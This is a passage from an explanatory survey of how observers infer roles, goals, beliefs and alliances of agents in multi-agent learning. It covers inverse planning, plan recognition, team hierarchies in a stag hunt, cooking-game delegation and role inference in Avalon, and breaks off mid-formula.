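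Hu and colleagues visualised the role representations with t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. The representations formed well-separated groups, but that is weak evidence of real roles, because the loss pushes apart whatever clusters k-means finds. Which agents were grouped together is more informative. In one battle, the two Marauders started in their own group and later joined most of the Marines to concentrate fire on the enemy, while two badly injured Marines split off. Towards the end, the dead agents again formed a group.

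### Roles that shape what an agent does next

In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) objected that a role should affect an agent's future as well as summarise its past. In their example, two drones have to put out two fires. If the drones start with similar observations, a method that infers roles from the past will probably give them the same role, and both will fly to the same fire.

R3DM therefore tries to maximise the mutual information between an agent's current role and its trajectory over the next k steps, given its history. As this is intractable, the researchers derive an approximate lower bound with two parts:

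E[log (p(z | e) / p(z))] + I(future; z | history)

In the first part, e is the embedding of the agent's history and z its role representation. R3DM maximises this part with ACORM's contrastive learning. The second part is new, and for a single step it splits into a term for the agent's action a and one for its next observation o′:

log (p(a | h, z) / p(a | h)) + log (p(o′ | h, z, a) / p(o′ | h, a))

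R3DM turns both terms into intrinsic rewards, which are bonuses added to the game's reward during training. For the action bonus, it compares the agent's action probabilities under its own role with the average under the roles of everyone in the team. An agent that would act differently in a teammate's role gets a larger bonus. For the observation bonus, R3DM trains two dynamics models, which predict what the agent will see next. Only one model receives the agent's role, and the bonus grows with how much better that model predicts than the other.

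The observation bonus is hard to interpret as evidence about roles. R3DM computes the role from the agent's own history, so once the history and the action are fixed, the role cannot change what the environment does. If including the role improves the model's predictions, the role is probably a convenient summary of the history. The action bonus avoids this difficulty because it is based on what the agent would do with a different role.

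R3DM predicts only one step ahead. Predicting two steps ahead did not significantly improve performance, and predicting five or ten steps ahead made it worse, probably because the model's errors build up.

Goel and colleagues compared R3DM with ACORM, QMIX (a standard method without roles, on which both build) and four methods that encourage grouping, diversity or exploration. They tested the methods on six of SMAC's harder maps and six scenarios from SMACv2, a later version that randomises unit types and starting positions, with five training runs each. R3DM raised final win rates by up to 20%, but in two of the three five-a-side SMACv2 scenarios it won about as often as ACORM, and all the methods struggled when ten agents faced eleven.

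To show how the roles differed, the researchers compared a battle fought by R3DM with one fought by ACORM. By step 20, ACORM's agents were all attacking together, and they later lost. One of R3DM's agents lured three enemies away while the rest split into two groups, and the team won. A person would recognise luring as a role, and the luring agent's role representation was distinct from those of the other agents. But the researchers chose this battle, and one example isn't enough to establish how often R3DM's roles are this clear.

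### When roles switch, and when they depend on the training run

How long a role lasts is partly a design choice. ROMA and ACORM update roles at every step, while RODE usually holds them for five. If C switched between serving and assisting every five steps, an observer might attribute the switches to events in the kitchen when they were caused by RODE's five-step interval.

*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should change their behaviour when something relevant happens, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out. In the paper's method, a network responds to each event by generating a small adjustment to the shared policy for each agent. These adjustments stay in place until the next event. The researchers tested the method on Pressure Plate, a task in which one agent has to stand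 on a plate to hold a door open until its teammates are through. The first agent can follow once a teammate is standing on a second plate on the far side. Only the event-based method solved the task. When the researchers let it assign behaviours only at the start, the last agent got stuck behind the door.

An observer can check what the switch means here, because it follows an identifiable event. However, the researchers defined the events in advance, so the method doesn't discover when roles should change. The network that assigns behaviours also needs every agent's observations.

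Roles can also differ between training runs that start from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) had already found that agents trained together can settle on several incompatible conventions in the same game. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether such conventions match what a designer would expect. Hong labelled three StarCraft unit types with intended roles: Strike for Marines, Vanguard for Marauders and Support for the healing Medivacs. The agents received these labels and used attention, a mechanism that weights different pieces of information, to decide how much to draw on each teammate. Averaging the weights by role over five seeds gives a "role-routing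 matrix" with these entries:

| Agent's role | Teammate with more weight | Teammate with less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Support (0.527) | Vanguard (0.473) |
| Vanguard | Strike (0.565) | Support (0.435) |
| Support | Strike (0.633) | Vanguard (0.367) |

An agent with no preference would give each of its two teammates an attention weight of 0.5. Hong had predicted that Strike would favour Support, and it did in four of the five seeds, though the average preference is slight. An earlier analysis with three seeds had suggested that Strike favoured Vanguard. The six averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 0.09, whereas Hong reports 0.246 for the entries. This suggests that individual runs have much stronger preferences, which differ between seeds and so partly cancel out in the averages. Removing one attention layer also reversed Strike's preference in most seeds. Hong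 concludes that "a 3-seed routing claim is not a claim", and warns that attention weights are not causal explanations.

### Useful roles and readable roles

A higher win rate is poor evidence that a role variable is meaningful to people, because the variable can help in other ways. RODE's performance fell to about the level of QMIX when every role could use all the actions and the action representations were removed. Random subsets of actions did no better than QMIX either. The benefit came mostly from having a smaller set of actions with similar effects to explore, which would help even if no one could name the set. R3DM still beat ACORM without contrastive learning, the part that makes roles distinct, so much of its gain seems to come from the bonuses for varied behaviour. Its final performance on one difficult map was also statistically indistinguishable with anything from two to eight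 roles, so the win rate could not be used to determine how many roles the team had.

Roles can also be easy to interpret without improving how well a team plays. Hong gave the same designer-defined role labels to a simpler network without attention. It won 48.0% of its battles with the labels and 46.4% without them, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

Tests on teams of other sizes give better evidence that a role is a pattern that different agents can take on. RODE's policy for six agents won half its battles on a new map with 18 agents, without further training of the policy. Hong's three-agent policy won 22.4% of nine-a-side battles, about twice the share won by a policy trained on nine-a-side battles from the start. Büchi and colleagues' method also kept working when they changed the number of agents. In ROMA, ACORM and R3DM, the evidence that roles are meaningful is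 mainly plots and selected episodes, which the researchers interpreted themselves.

Agents can also specialise without a role variable. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), seven small language models, each with its own trained adjustments, played Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans up. Three became eaters, with about 57 to 60 apples each, three became cleaners and ate none, and one hardly moved. The same training produced a high-scoring pair in the cooking game Overcooked, but one agent did nearly all the work and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. An observer who knew only the score might have thought the two worked well together. *ExRole* goes beyond letting roles emerge and turns the past trajectories of language-model teams into explicit roles.

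## Inferring one agent's goal from its actions

Clusters and role variables describe how an agent tends to behave, but not what its goal is. An observer may know that C spent part of an episode at the chopping board without knowing whether C went there to help A. With inverse planning, the observer lists the goals C might have, works out what C would probably do for each, and compares these predictions with what C did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) put this idea into the Bayesian form that much later work uses.

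### From goals to actions and back

The observer starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each goal before any actions. A planner then supplies the probability of each action for an agent with a given goal, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(g | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

Here g is a goal and sₜ is the state in which the agent took action aₜ. The symbol ∝ means that the observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying the action probabilities assumes that, given the goal and the current state, the agent's next action does not depend on its earlier ones.

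The planner needs some idea of what makes an action sensible. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. If agents always followed the best plan, a single detour would rule a goal out completely. Real agents make mistakes, so the researchers used the Boltzmann rule (also called softmax), which makes better actions more likely without making worse ones impossible:

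P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s for an agent with goal g. In a maze, it is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with a. The sum runs over every action a′ the agent could take. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks high-value actions. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action.

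### C walks towards the chopping board

Suppose C is standing between the serving hatch and the chopping board. It is going either to serve or to help chop, and the observer gives each goal a prior probability of one half. C can step towards the board or the hatch, and each step lowers its reward by 1. A step the wrong way adds two steps to C's route, because C has to come back. A step towards the board is therefore worth 2 more than a step towards the hatch if C is going to help chop, and 2 less if it is going to serve.

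With β = 1, C steps towards the board with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 if it wants to help and 0.12 if it wants to serve. After one such step, the odds of "help" are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Each further step multiplies the odds by e².

| Steps towards the board | Probability of "help", β = 1 | Probability of "help", β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

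C's movements are the same in both columns, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from how rational the observer assumes C to be. With β = 0.25, C would have to take eight steps towards the board before the probability of "help" reached 0.98.

If the observer assumes β = 1 but C behaves as if β were 0.25, the observer will be badly overconfident. When C takes two steps towards the board, it will be on its way to serve 27% of the time, but the observer will expect 2%. To avoid this, the observer can estimate β from episodes in which C's goal is already known. If C takes the better of the two steps 88% of the time, β is about 1, and if it does so 62% of the time, β is about 0.25. These estimates of β depend on the units of value, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.

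Even with a good estimate of β, an observer may misjudge a trained agent's goal. The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes at different steps as independent, but a neural network may make the same mistake whenever it receives similar observations. If C's network confuses the hatch with the board, C could walk the wrong way for several steps, and the observer would wrongly count each step as new evidence that C wants to help.

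The result also depends on the prior. An observer who knows that C is officially the server might give "help" a prior of only 0.1. With β = 1, the probability of "help" is then 0.45 after one step and 0.86 after two. Using this knowledge may be sensible, but it biases any later check of whether C kept to its intended role, because the prior already favours that role.

### What people infer from a path

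Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this pattern. Participants watched a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people saw part of a path and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach its goal one or more times and predicted its route from a new starting point.

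The researchers compared these judgements with three inverse-planning models and a simple rule that uses only the alien's latest move. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
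| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence for inverse planning, because the latest-move rule reached 0.96 without any planning. On most paths, the alien headed fairly directly for one place, and all the models gave similar answers. The best evidence comes from a few paths where the models disagreed. In one maze, a wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to place B, but the alien walked around the wall. Its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, yet people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. An alien heading for B would probably have used the gap. Unlike the latest-move rule, the planning models capture this inference.

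The three planning models also explain differently why C chopped in its first episode. If C had one fixed goal, chopping was a mistake. If goals can change, C switched to helping for a while. If a goal can include an intermediate step, C chopped so that it would have another dish to serve.

A long enough list of stops can explain any path, so the model gives goals with an extra stop a lower prior. In the third experiment, people were more likely to infer a stop when it required a long detour, and when the alien passed through the same place from several starting points. C chopped in only one of its two episodes, so there is little reason yet to think that chopping is a regular part of how it serves.

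These correlations measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. The researchers designed the paths themselves, so there was no independent agent with a real goal against which to check the inferences of the people or the model. The experiments also suggest that people adjust how much rationality they assume. For the best model in each experiment, the best-fitting β was 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that β was low in the second experiment partly because participants read in the instructions that scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go".

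### When the agent may be wrong about the world

The planner described so far assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents with incomplete or false beliefs. In its main example, a student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and returns to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he wanted Mexican food most, and that he had falsely believed the Mexican truck was behind the building. The paper's model gave similar answers. A planner that assumes the student always knows where the trucks are can't explain the detour this way, because he wouldn't have looked for a truck he knew was absent.

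To make this inference, the observer considers combinations of beliefs and desires. For a single action, the model combines four probabilities:

P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The rightmost term is the observer's prior over the student's initial belief B₀, his desires D and the situation S. Moving left, the next term gives the probability of what the student sees, P, which depends on his line of sight. The third term describes how his belief changes to B₁, and the last gives the probability of his action A, again using the Boltzmann rule.

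In the kitchen, C might walk to the board because it wants to serve and wrongly believes that a finished dish is there. Suppose the observer assigns a prior of 0.1 to this explanation, 0.5 to "help", and 0.4 to C wanting to serve and correctly believing that the dish is at the hatch. With β = 1, two steps towards the board raise the probability of "help" to only 0.82, compared with 0.98 when the observer ignored false beliefs. A helper and a mistaken server would walk to the board in the same way, so the probability can never rise above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, however far C walks. To distinguish them, the observer needs to know what C could see, or what C does when it arrives and finds no dish.

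Inferences about belief can also reveal facts about the world. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a treasure-hunt game in which some players needed an amulet but didn't know which wizard had it. They could search for it themselves or, at a small cost, watch another player who knew. In one map, the other player's right turn at the third step showed which wizard had the amulet. The predictions of a model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the cost of watching against the cost of searching correlated at 0.83 with how long people chose to watch. This is about as high as could be expected, since the correlation between two halves of the participants was 0.80.

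### Plan recognition as planning

The methods above need the value of every action in every state the agent visits, for each possible goal, and they assume that the record has no gaps. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) instead uses a planner, a program that ordinarily finds a plan for a known goal. The observer describes the possible actions and their effects, and the planner finds an optimal way to reach each goal. In this first version, a goal remains possible only if one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the order observed. The plan can include other actions between them, so the method works with incomplete records, but one inefficient action could rule out the agent's true goal.

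A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner replaced this strict test with a comparison of two costs:

Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Let Δ be the cost of the lowest-cost plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan for G that does not. The odds of observing O are exp(−βΔ), so a goal gains support when avoiding the observed actions would have raised the cost of reaching it. The observer runs the planner twice for each goal, converts the odds into probabilities, and applies Bayes' rule as before.

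Suppose an agent that can move only up, down, left or right starts by moving up. Three goals lie above it, one straight ahead and one to each side. The move is on a shortest path to all three, so the 2009 method cannot distinguish them. But an agent going straight ahead would need two extra steps to avoid the move, while one going to either side could have moved sideways first without taking extra steps. With β = 1 and equal priors, the goal straight ahead gets a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

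In another example, an agent takes an indirect path to E through a grid with six possible goals. The path isn't optimal for any of them, so the earlier method rules out all six. The later method favours A, B and C after three steps, C and D after seven, and only E after eleven.

Considering only optimal plans saves a lot of computation but can distort the probabilities. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans and only one contains the observed actions. The best plan with those actions is then no better or worse than the best plan without them, so the method gives the actions a probability of one half. If the agent chose among the four plans at random, the probability would be one in four. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) generalises the approach by comparing observations with a distribution over estimated solution paths, instead of only the optimal ones.

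Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six kinds of problem. In one, an agent stacked six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the observer saw only some of its actions. With an optimal planner, the method always rated the true word among the most likely. But an average of six words tied for most likely when the observer saw 10% of the actions, compared with about two at 50%. The optimal planner took about 20 to 35 minutes per problem. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but when the observer saw 50% of the actions, the true word was among the most likely only 54% of the time. A third planner, which searched for up to four minutes, matched the optimal planner in most cases.

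The block-stacking agent followed optimal plans, which suits a method that assumes efficient behaviour, but the agents in two of the other problem types followed suboptimal plans. One of these was a kitchen, where the observer had to infer from the objects and appliances someone used whether they were making breakfast, lunch or dinner. The true meal was among the most likely 88% of the time when the observer saw 10% of the actions, and always when it saw 50% or more. The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the agent and the observer know the starting state, so it wouldn't directly handle C's possible false belief about the dish.

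### Too many goals to list

Bayes' rule can only compare the goals on the observer's list. If C is going to the board to fetch a knife, and the list contains only "help" and "serve", the observer will conclude after two steps that C is almost certainly going to help. A longer list reduces this risk but requires more planning. The inference algorithm in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) goes through every combination of goals, rewards, action costs and initial beliefs. With ten options for each, it would have to update the probabilities of 10,000 combinations after every action. In that method, a language model writes the description of the environment that the planner needs, so the observer doesn't have to write it by hand, but this doesn't shorten the list.

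Language models can also propose the list of hypotheses. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), someone has to book a restaurant for Alice without knowing what she likes. A language model generates 20 hypotheses about her preferences and the actions she might take, and the method updates the probability of each hypothesis as Alice acts. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to decide which mental variables to include, such as beliefs or goals, and adjusts this choice before running the inference. In both cases, the answer depends on whether the language model proposes the right possibility.

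The language model can also supply the action probabilities, in place of a planner. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, did this for videos of people searching for objects in simulated apartments. They trained a small model on examples of such behaviour and used it to correct a much larger model. If training doubles the small model's probability that someone who wants milk will open the fridge, the method doubles the large model's probability too, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

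The method answered 81.3% of questions about the people's goals and beliefs correctly, compared with 93.0% for human participants. Without the extra training, increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%. General knowledge about how people look for things is useful in an apartment, but it may be a poor guide to a game-playing agent whose habits don't resemble a person's.

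Some methods skip the explicit calculation. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly from the observed behaviour. This avoids planning for every hypothesis, but it leaves no separate action probabilities to check when the answer looks wrong. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model with no special training to rate a given list of goals. In one sample of its reasoning, the model was given only the observation that an agent put down block D, and it rated every goal equally likely on the grounds that nothing distinguished them. Equal ratings are sensible if the action suits every goal equally well, but the model hadn't calculated whether it does.

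### Goals written as programs

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents goals such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" as short Python programs. A program takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns the goals, their order and any constraints, so the same program can be used with different utensils in another kitchen. A list of end states can't easily express such a goal, because the details depend on which utensils are present.

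A model that processes images and text watches one to three demonstrations and proposes several programs, each describing a possible goal. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the person's real goal. It compares what the person did with other ways of achieving the same thing, since a detour suggests an extra goal only if there was a better direct route. The score also accounts for coincidences. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, "put the mug on the coaster without tilting it" is a better explanation than "put the mug on the coaster", because most ways of moving the mug would have tilted it at some point. The model receives the scores, revises its programs and tries again.

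The researchers tested this on 35 simulated tasks in which an agent rearranged objects on a table. They compared it with a version in which the model revised its programs without the planner's scores. The results table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in a new scene.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
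| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with added conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Additional demonstrations helped much more when the planner scored the programs, probably because the planner could use each one to reject programs that had fitted by luck. On a real robot arm, the method inferred the right program for three of four longer tasks. With three demonstrations, its plans for new scenes succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 10% without the scores. In some of the failures, the method had identified the goal correctly, but the planner couldn't find a way to achieve it in a cluttered scene.

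Zandonati and colleagues note that their method keeps only the best program at the end and discards the probabilities of the others. An observer would need those probabilities to know how sure to be about C, and would also need a planner that covers everything C can do. The robot's planner handled only picking up, moving and placing objects.

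## Inferring teams, alliances and hidden roles

An agent's best action often depends on what other agents are about to do. In the kitchen, C may walk to the chopping board because C and A are following a joint plan in which A fetches and C chops. If the agents had separate rewards, C might also go there to keep A away from the board, or to help A reach a goal that earns C no reward. The planners described so far treat other agents as part of the environment, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

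The observer also has far more hypotheses to compare. Three agents can form teams in five ways: all together, any two against the third, or each alone. With four agents there are 15 ways, and with ten there are 115,975. Each agent may also be mistaken about who is on its side.

### Building teams from simple parts

In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) build hypotheses about teams from a few parts instead of listing every possible alliance. They start with a stochastic game, in which several agents act at once and each has its own reward, and a base policy for each agent that ignores the others, such as moving at random. They then use three operators to build the hypotheses from these parts.

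Best response takes a game with one agent and returns the policy that earns that agent the most reward. Joint planning takes a game with several agents and plans as if a single controller moved them all to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each agent then carries out its own part of the plan. Replacement takes a game and the policies of some of its agents, and returns a smaller game in which those agents' moves are a predictable part of the environment:

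T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a stands for the remaining agents' actions, b for the replaced agents' actions, and π for the replaced agents' policy. The sum is over all b.

Replacement turns policies into games, and the other two operators turn games into policies, so an observer can chain them. Suppose A expects B and C to cooperate against it. The observer first replaces A with its base policy, then uses joint planning to find what B and C would do together against such a simple opponent. Replacing B and C with that joint plan leaves a game with only A, and A's best response is the policy of an agent that expects an alliance against it. Shum and colleagues call such a chain a composable team hierarchy. Without joint planning, the chains reduce to the older idea of level-K reasoning, in which each agent best responds to slightly simpler versions of the others and never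 gives up any of its own reward to help a partner.

A hierarchy describes how one agent sees the others, so the observer infers one for each agent. For example, A may be cooperating with B while B is preparing to betray A. The observer uses the same Bayesian updating as before, with hierarchies in place of goals. Chains can be of any length, so the observer has to limit their length or give longer ones a lower prior. Shum and colleagues considered only chains of depth one in their experiments and gave them equal priors.

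### Stags and hares

The experiments used a hunting game on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for 1 point. To catch a stag, at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment, and they split its 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything.

In a simplified case, one step towards a hare is much stronger evidence against teamwork than one step towards a stag is for it. Hunter A can step towards either animal. If A is hunting with B, the stag is worth 20 to the team and the hare 1. If A is hunting alone and expects no help, the stag is worth nothing and the hare 1. With β = 1, a lone hunter steps towards the stag 27% of the time and a team member almost always does. Starting from even odds, one step towards the stag therefore raises the probability of teamwork to 0.79, while one step towards the hare lowers it to less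 than one in a hundred million.

Shum and colleagues showed nine scenes to 37 people, a few moves at a time. In one scene, B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C went for a hare at the last moment. In another, A followed B towards a stag and then turned back for a hare. That one reversal changed both people's judgements and the model's answer about who was on whose team.

At three points in each scene, participants rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating, which gave 81 average ratings. The model matched these ratings better when it averaged over all the hierarchies, weighted by their probabilities, than when it used only the most likely one. Its inferences were still more confident than the participants' ratings. In one scene, it also took longer than participants to place B and C on the same team, and a higher prior on cooperation brought its judgements closer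 to theirs. When participants predicted each hunter's next move, the model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7, better than those of a level-K model.

As in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, these results measure agreement with people. Shum and colleagues set β to 1 for the ratings and 5 for the predictions, because participants gave ratings on a slider and predictions as a single choice. Hunters on the same team always had to converge on one stag, so an observer who only noted which hunters were approaching the same animal might have done fairly well. The researchers therefore propose testing the method where teammates can help from a distance, for example by opening a door.

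### Dividing up the cooking

Agents can use the same kind of inference to choose their own actions. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Delegation for teams that cannot communicate, and tested it in kitchens based on the game Overcooked. A recipe consists of sub-tasks, such as bringing a tomato to a knife, some of which must be done before others. Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation of agents to sub-tasks, including those in which several agents share a sub-task.

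If A and C could each chop or serve, there would be four possible allocations. Suppose both step towards the chopping board, and each step is 7.4 times as likely from an agent that is going to chop, as in the earlier example. With equal priors, the probability that both are going to chop is 0.78. But suppose the observer assumes that two agents never share a sub-task unless both are serving. The same two steps then give a probability of 0.47 that only A is going to chop, 0.47 that only C is, and 0.06 that neither is. The observer would be almost sure that one agent was going to chop and the other to serve, because the assumption rules out the most likely explanation, that both are going to chop.

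Bayesian Delegation starts from a prior that rules out sub-tasks that can't begin yet and favours allocations that the agents could finish quickly. At each step, an agent picks the most likely allocation and plans its own part. If it shares a sub-task, it uses joint planning. Otherwise it predicts how the others will carry out their sub-tasks and best responds to that, much as in a team hierarchy.

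The table gives the average number of time steps that teams of identical agents needed to finish a recipe, with a limit of 100.

| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same priors, but no learning from behaviour | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal priors, with learning from behaviour | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| No sharing of sub-tasks | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each agent takes its own quickest sub-task | 71.1 | 75.9 |

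Learning from behaviour saved only about two steps with two agents, so most of the benefit came from the priors. It saved about seven with three agents, probably because they could obstruct one another in more ways. A team's speed is therefore weak evidence that its members have read one another correctly, since sensible priors can account for much of that speed.

Each agent bases its beliefs only on what everyone can see and ignores what it privately knows about its own intention. So an outside observer could run the same calculation on a log, if the log recorded the full state of the kitchen and the observer knew the list of sub-tasks. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the work, reports that people who watched the agents drew similar conclusions about what each was doing.

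### Joining an unfamiliar team

*Role-Based Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Genter, Agmon and Stone, 2013) considers an agent that joins a team with no chance to agree on a plan beforehand, like someone joining a casual football match abroad. The newcomer infers which role each teammate is playing, then takes the role that adds most to the team's score, which may not be the role it plays best. The teammates don't need any notion of roles, because the roles are only a summary of their behaviour that helps the newcomer choose.

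One test was a version of Pac-Man in which attackers eat the food on the opponents' side and defenders protect their own. The team scores below are for a newcomer and one teammate playing against two opponents. The worst possible score is 0.09 and the best is 0.88.

| Teammate's role | Newcomer attacks | Newcomer defends |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Defender | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The team loses 0.07 if the newcomer mistakes an attacker for a defender, and 0.40 if it makes the opposite mistake, because a team with no attackers eats nothing. By these figures, the newcomer should defend only if it is more than about 85% sure that its teammate is attacking. An inference method that returned only the most likely role would not give the newcomer enough information to decide.

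Genter and colleagues assumed that the newcomer already knew everyone else's role, and tested only how it should choose its own. They compared formulas for predicting how much an extra attacker or defender would add. In the game against two opponents, a formula in which a role's value doesn't depend on how many agents already fill it led to the wrong choice in 19 of the 29 situations with a clear right answer. The best formula in which each extra agent in a role adds less than the one before chose correctly in all 29. But the newcomer needed some experience of each new task. Settings fitted to a game with six opponents led to 14 wrong choices on a different map with two opponents.

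### Players who hide their side

Unlike cooks, players in hidden-role games have reason to disguise what they are doing. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepRole, a program that plays *The Resistance: Avalon* with five players. Three belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other's identity. In each round, the players vote on which two or three of them to send on a mission. Those who go then vote secretly on whether it succeeds or fails, and a single vote to fail makes it fail. Only spies may vote to fail. Everyone learns how many players voted to fail, but not who they were.

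The Resistance wins if three missions succeed and the spies then fail to identify Merlin, a Resistance player who knows who the spies are. One spy, the Assassin, gets a single guess at Merlin's identity. Merlin therefore has to guide the team without seeming to know too much, so both sides have something to hide.

There are 60 ways to assign the roles, since any of the five players can be Merlin, any of the remaining four can be the Assassin, and any of the remaining three can be the second spy. DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment. It updates these by estimating how likely each player would have been to act as they did in their assigned role, and sets the probability to zero for any assignment that contradicts what has happened in the game. If two players go on a mission and one of them votes to fail, they can't both belong to the Resistance, which eliminates 18 assignments.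 The other 42 remain, including those in which both are spies but only one voted to fail. DeepRole needs this explicit check because it calculates each player's likelihood separately, and either player, considered alone, could have been loyal.

A successful mission is harder to interpret, because spies may let it succeed to win trust. Before a two-person mission, the probability that neither member is a spy is 0.3. If spies always sabotaged, a success would clear both members. If each spy sabotages half the time, a success raises the probability only to 0.48, and if spies never sabotage at this stage, it stays at 0.3. The observer therefore needs a theory of how spies behave as well as the rules of the game.

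DeepRole learns what behaviour to expect from each role by playing against itself. It uses counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better, and neural networks that estimate each side's chances of winning from later positions. This procedure converges to an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but it is not guaranteed to do so with five players. Human spies may also sabotage less often than DeepRole predicts, in which case it will underestimate the chance that they are spies after a successful mission.

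DeepRole beat several hand-written and learned programs in simulation, and on a popular Avalon website it outperformed people as both a teammate and an opponent. These wins don't directly measure how accurately it inferred roles, since winning also depends on voting well and hiding one's own role.

DeepRole ignored conversation, although accusations and false claims are a large part of the game. *CSP4SDG* (2025) combines dialogue with votes and missions in Avalon and the similar game Mafia. Established facts, such as the revealed role of a player killed in the night, are constraints that every role assignment must satisfy. A claim such as "I am Percival" (another Resistance role) only changes the scores of the assignments, because the speaker may be lying. Loyal players also lie, and *CSP4SDG* separately labels the games in which at least one loyal player made a false claim about a role.

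### Friends, rivals and physical limits

An observer may have only a record of movement, without votes or a list of sub-tasks. *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 500 animations in which two simple shapes push objects, chase each other or get in each other's way. Each shape has one of 36 goals, and the pair's relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial. A simulator produced the animations, so the true goals and relationships are known, unlike in the stag hunt.

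The model SIMPLE proposes goals, a relationship and a strength for each agent, simulates the movements that would follow, and compares them with the recording. It includes strength because an agent that leaves an object where it is may be too weak to move it. The model then revises its proposals, concentrating on the parts of the recording that the simulation matches badly.

People identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships correctly in 100 test videos. SIMPLE's accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs on relationships, or on goals in three of the four types of scene. In the fourth type, where both agents wanted to move the same object to different places, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals and people identified 76%. SIMPLE often misclassified an agent that wanted the object as one that only wanted to obstruct the other. SocialGNN, a neural network trained on the animations,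 got every relationship in these scenes wrong. Two agents tugging at one object move together, and SocialGNN often classified this as cooperation. An analyst who clusters agents by how closely their movements match could make the same mistake.

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat a relationship as something that changes the cost of an action, much as a wall changes the cost of a route. Their model adds physical effort to social discomfort, which it calculates as

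discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

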